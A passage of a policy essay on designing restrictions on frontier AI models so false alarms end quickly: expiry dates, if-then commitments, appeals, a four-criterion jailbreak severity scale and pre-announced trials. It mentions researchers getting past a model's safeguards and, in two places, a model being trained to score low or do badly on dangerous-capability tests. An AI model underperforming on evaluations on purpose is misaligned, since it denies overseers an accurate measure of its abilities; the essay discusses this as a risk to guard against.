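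Security specialists vetted by Anthropic also accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). If monitoring stopped nine in ten misuses in the example, the acceptable risk per person would rise to about one in 53,000. But monitoring is itself a burden, and a firm with secret code or patient data may prefer the weaker model.

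### Decide in advance when it ends

An expiry date makes it less likely that a restriction will outlast its justification. In the earlier example of a system that would be useful for twenty years, a one-year restriction with a 50% chance of becoming permanent is justified only if the probability of danger is at least 11.6%. If an expiry date reduces the chance of permanence to 20%, that threshold falls to 5.7%. People who worry about the danger therefore also have reason to want expiry dates, which make early action easier to justify.

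President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), called for a voluntary framework with a time limit. Under it, developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

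The right time limit on a restriction depends on how quickly testers stop finding new problems. Suppose they find 60% of serious flaws in 14 days, 80% in 30 days and 90% in 90 days. Extending the limit from 14 to 30 days lets them find another 1.25% of the flaws a day, but extending it from 30 to 90 days lets them find only 0.17% a day. If each day of delay does the same harm, serious flaws have to be 7.5 times as likely, or as damaging, to justify the second extension as to justify the first.

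However, the order limits only the first stage, not how long a model may stay with trusted partners before everyone else can use it. The public could still wait for months even if a developer kept to the 30 days.

A restriction with a fixed end date can also expire before anyone has dealt with the danger. Officials could instead state a condition for lifting it, such as two independent teams failing to get past a repaired safeguard. That ties the ending to evidence, but the restriction may never end if nobody funds the teams. It seems better to combine the two, so that a restriction lapses on a fixed date unless officials publish evidence that the condition remains unmet. Even then, renewal can become routine. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, yet presidents were still renewing the one declared over Iran in 1979 more than forty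 years later.

Saying in advance when a restriction will end also helps customers plan. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies find every internal tool that used the two models and consider disabling or rerouting it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 after 19 days, and some of those companies would presumably have just waited if they had known that it would.

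### Prepare now, restrict later

A developer can also promise to restrict a model only if it reaches a stated level of ability. Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety research who later joined Anthropic, called such promises "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, then the developer must delay its release until strong safeguards are in place.

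A developer can avoid restricting weak models needlessly by preparing safeguards in advance and committing to use them only on models that tests show are dangerous. Suppose it expects to release five models, only one of which will be dangerous, and each restriction would cost 100. Restricting all five would cost 500. If preparing the safeguards costs 10, restricting only the dangerous model brings the total to 110. But the developer has to recognize the dangerous model. If its tests have a 10% chance of missing that model, the commitment is better than restricting all five only if the resulting disaster would cost less than 4,000.

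The closest thing to a test of this idea was Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. The company had described the protections in advance and had them ready when it needed them, which favors the approach. However, it activated them without having determined that the model had reached the threshold. In practice, the condition changed from "if the model can do this" to "if we can't rule out that it can", which gives more protection but brings back many of the false alarms the commitment was supposed to avoid.

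The developer usually also decides whether its own model has met the condition. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic for relying largely on subjective evidence about chemical and biological risks. Anthropic let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for some other risks, but it disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones. An outside assessor could catch a company that overlooks a danger to protect its sales, and could also tell the company when a filter is unnecessary.

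The main objection to if-then commitments is that a company can rewrite them when they become expensive. Anthropic did so in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to stop training under certain conditions. But a commitment that nobody could change would also be dangerous, because a company that had chosen a bad threshold would be stuck with a false alarm. A waiting period could help. If a company had to announce any weakening six months before it took effect, it could still correct a bad threshold, but it couldn't drop a good one the week a rival released a better model. The company could also abandon the waiting period, unless a law or contract enforced it.

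### Notice, reasons and appeal

People can correct a mistaken restriction sooner if they know the reasons for it and have somewhere to challenge them. Anthropic had little of either in June 2026. Greenberg Traurig notes that the company said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and that the restriction was the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model, so there was no established practice to follow.

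In their open letter, the security professionals asked for rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with fair and transparent enforcement. They also wanted the government to restrict AI only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models, and for a lasting, transparent process that lets defenders know what access they can count on. Equal rules would suit Anthropic, whose rivals had kept their models online, but would also make it harder for attackers to switch to another company's model.

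The executive order offers much less than either of them wanted. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based on a classified process for testing their hacking abilities. Secrecy may be justified, since a published test could show attackers what to look for or let developers train a model to score low. But a company can't easily prepare for a threshold it doesn't know, and outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible.

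The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but this gives developers only limited protection. Government departments keep their other legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic ten days later. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, and the framework has not been published.

The Center for American Progress comes closest to proposing a real appeal. It would let the president restrict an AI model temporarily, but would require disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. If the evidence included secret intelligence about China, a judge could examine it in private.

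Officials could restrict a model at once and defend the decision on appeal a few days later. Suppose mistaken orders last 18 days without a review, and reviewers would lift 80% of them on day three. The average mistaken order would then last six days. But suppose the reviewers would also wrongly lift 10% of justified orders. If half of all orders are mistaken, the review is worthwhile only if a missed danger would do less damage than 120 days without the model. If nine in ten are mistaken, the limit rises to 1,080 days. The value of an appeal therefore depends on how often officials are wrong and how accurate the reviewers are.

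Good reviewers cost money. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which has an operating budget of $15 million, needs $84 million a year to carry out the administration's own AI plan. The $69 million gap is small compared with the revenue a developer can lose when its best model goes offline.

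### A shared scale for broken safeguards

When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious that was. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
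|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can already do the same | Even experts could work significantly faster |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

A jailbreak's severity can be judged by what an attacker gains from it and how soon someone could use it to cause harm. A developer could fix a minor jailbreak in its next routine update and save emergency measures for a severe one. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids, Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

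A shared scale of jailbreak severity could prevent overreaction, because "researchers broke the safeguards" can describe either a trivial failure or a catastrophic one. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would have scored low on breadth, and low on capability gain because much weaker models could do the same things. One source familiar with the dispute told Axios that the government might not have imposed export controls if such a scale had existed. That is plausible if the jailbreak was the main concern, but the scale would not have resolved the suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos.

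If the developer adds up the four scores, a jailbreak that provides no new capability can outrank a far more dangerous one. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3. A famous, easy, general jailbreak that reveals only what any search engine could find would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A difficult and little-known one that greatly helps expert hackers with one kind of attack might score 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. Multiplying by the capability gain would avoid this, since a jailbreak that adds nothing would then score zero however easy it was.

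A score also covers only the jailbreak already found, not the worse ones it might lead to. If the developer does the scoring, it has an obvious reason to score low. Amazon and the government could have scored the June report separately, and a large gap between their scores and Anthropic's would at least have shown where they disagreed.

### Say what would prove the alarm false

A developer that states how likely it thinks the danger is can also say in advance what evidence would change its mind. For example, a developer that puts the chance of serious misuse at 3% and considers a filter worthwhile above 1% could announce a trial in which novices attempt relevant laboratory work with either the unfiltered model or a search engine. Suppose the two groups would do equally well 90% of the time if the model is harmless and 20% of the time if it is dangerous. If they do equally well, the chance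 of danger falls to about 0.7%, and the developer should remove the filter. If a dangerous model would produce that result 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 1.4%, and the filter should stay.

Doing this calculation before the trial prevents the developer from deciding afterwards that no result is good enough, and critics from treating a weak trial as proof of safety. But a developer eager to sell the unfiltered model could train it to do badly in the trial. Outside testers could reduce that risk by announcing the kind of trial but keeping the exact tasks secret.

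The developer should then publish the result, even if it is only that nobody knows yet. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said the model might not need the ASL-3 protections. That was a good start, but Anthropic never published a final verdict on the model. Reporting a false alarm is embarrassing, but other developers could learn from the mistake, and in experiments with vaccine messages, openness about drawbacks increased trust in health authorities.

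### Cheaper alarms, and dangers that don't wait

Making restrictions less costly can increase the number of false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, with a disaster 100 times as bad as a restriction, the developer did best with a test that raised 98 false alarms. If better design halves the cost of each restriction, a more sensitive test that raises 392 false alarms becomes the better choice. The total expected cost, including disasters, falls from 316C to 226C, where C is the original cost of one restriction, but the cost of the false alarms doubles from 98C to 196C. The people whose harmless work gets blocked are therefore worse off as a group, even though society as a whole is better off.

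If a restriction becomes less burdensome only for the people imposing it, the extra alarms that result may not be worthwhile overall. An official who quietly asks a company to delay a model avoids a public fight, but customers wait just as long.

Many of these measures also take time, which a sudden danger may not allow. If a general jailbreak spread online overnight, officials who had to give notice, collect scores and try a narrow filter first might act too late to prevent harm. It would be safer to let them impose a broad restriction immediately and require them to narrow or justify it within days. This works only while the developer still controls the model. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can reliably limit it to vetted users, send its riskiest requests to a weaker model or switch it off during a review. Any restriction on such a model has to come before release, when the evidence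 is weakest and a false alarm is hardest to rule out.
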